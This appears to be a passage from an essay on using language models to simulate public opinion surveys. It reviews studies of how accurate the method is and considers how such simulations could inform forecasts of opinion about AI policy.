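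Organisers have begun to replace some human players with AI. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a 2026 wargame on Arctic defence in which an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside specialists then judged whether its behaviour was plausible. This is a weak test, because experts can find an unlikely sequence of events very plausible, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. A language model that imitates the public is easier to check, because researchers can compare its answers with a real survey.

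### Simulated publics

To simulate a public, a researcher describes a person, say a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, to a language model and has the model answer a survey question as that person. The researcher repeats this for thousands of imagined people, in the same proportions as the real population, and adds up the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this emulation. The alternative is to ask the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer.

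Some of the error in a simulated poll can come from how the replies are sorted. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the simulated people reply in their own words, and another model sorts the replies into the survey's categories. Its agreement with an expert's sorting was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular. The study gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of real participants in a US election survey. For the 2020 election, the model's choice between the candidates matched the participant's about 89% of the time. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the result. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, and one of the candidates was already president, so anyone with that information could have guessed most of the votes.

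Opinions about new events are harder to simulate, and they matter most for AI. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-Based Political Issue Polling*, found that ChatGPT reproduced partisan differences on established issues such as abortion bans. It did badly on US involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began after its training data ended. ChatGPT predicted that liberals would be more opposed than conservatives, as they had been in earlier wars, but conservatives were more opposed. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with AI, because the parties' positions on it are still forming.

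In tests from 2025, stronger models still had this problem. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with human answers from 20 datasets. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely, the best model scored 40.8. Larger models did better, so the newest ones would probably score higher. However, the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant made it worse at questions on which people disagree, which include most political questions.

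Giving a model more information about each person it simulated improved accuracy less than researchers had hoped. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared real Americans' answers in 19 new studies with those of a model given detailed information about each person. Many of the questions were new, so the model could not have seen their results. The simulated people were about 75% accurate, as were simpler simulations based only on demographics. The detailed simulations were less accurate on political subjects than on personality and social behaviour.

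Models have done better at predicting how people respond to a particular message. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. A simulated public may therefore help answer conditional questions, such as which of two arguments for an AI law would persuade more people.

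Turning that into a forecast also requires assumptions about later events. Suppose a model's training data ended in June 2026. Its simulated Americans will answer as if the break-in at Hugging Face that July had not happened. A researcher can describe the break-in to them and ask again, to estimate how people react after reading about it. But a forecast of opinion in 2028 also depends on the incidents, elections and products of the next two years, and someone has to supply those too. If three versions of 2028 lead to simulated support for a licensing law of 55%, 65% and 80%, the forecaster still needs a probability for each version to estimate the likely result.

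Researchers could test how far to trust such numbers by recording a model's answers to many questions before surveys take place, on events later than its training data, and scoring them against the results. The model would need to predict better than the assumption that opinion has not changed since the last survey, which would have done well on belief in AI sentience between 2021 and 2024. If it did so repeatedly, a forecaster could use the size of its past errors to estimate the probability that, say, support for a licensing law will exceed 60% in the next poll.
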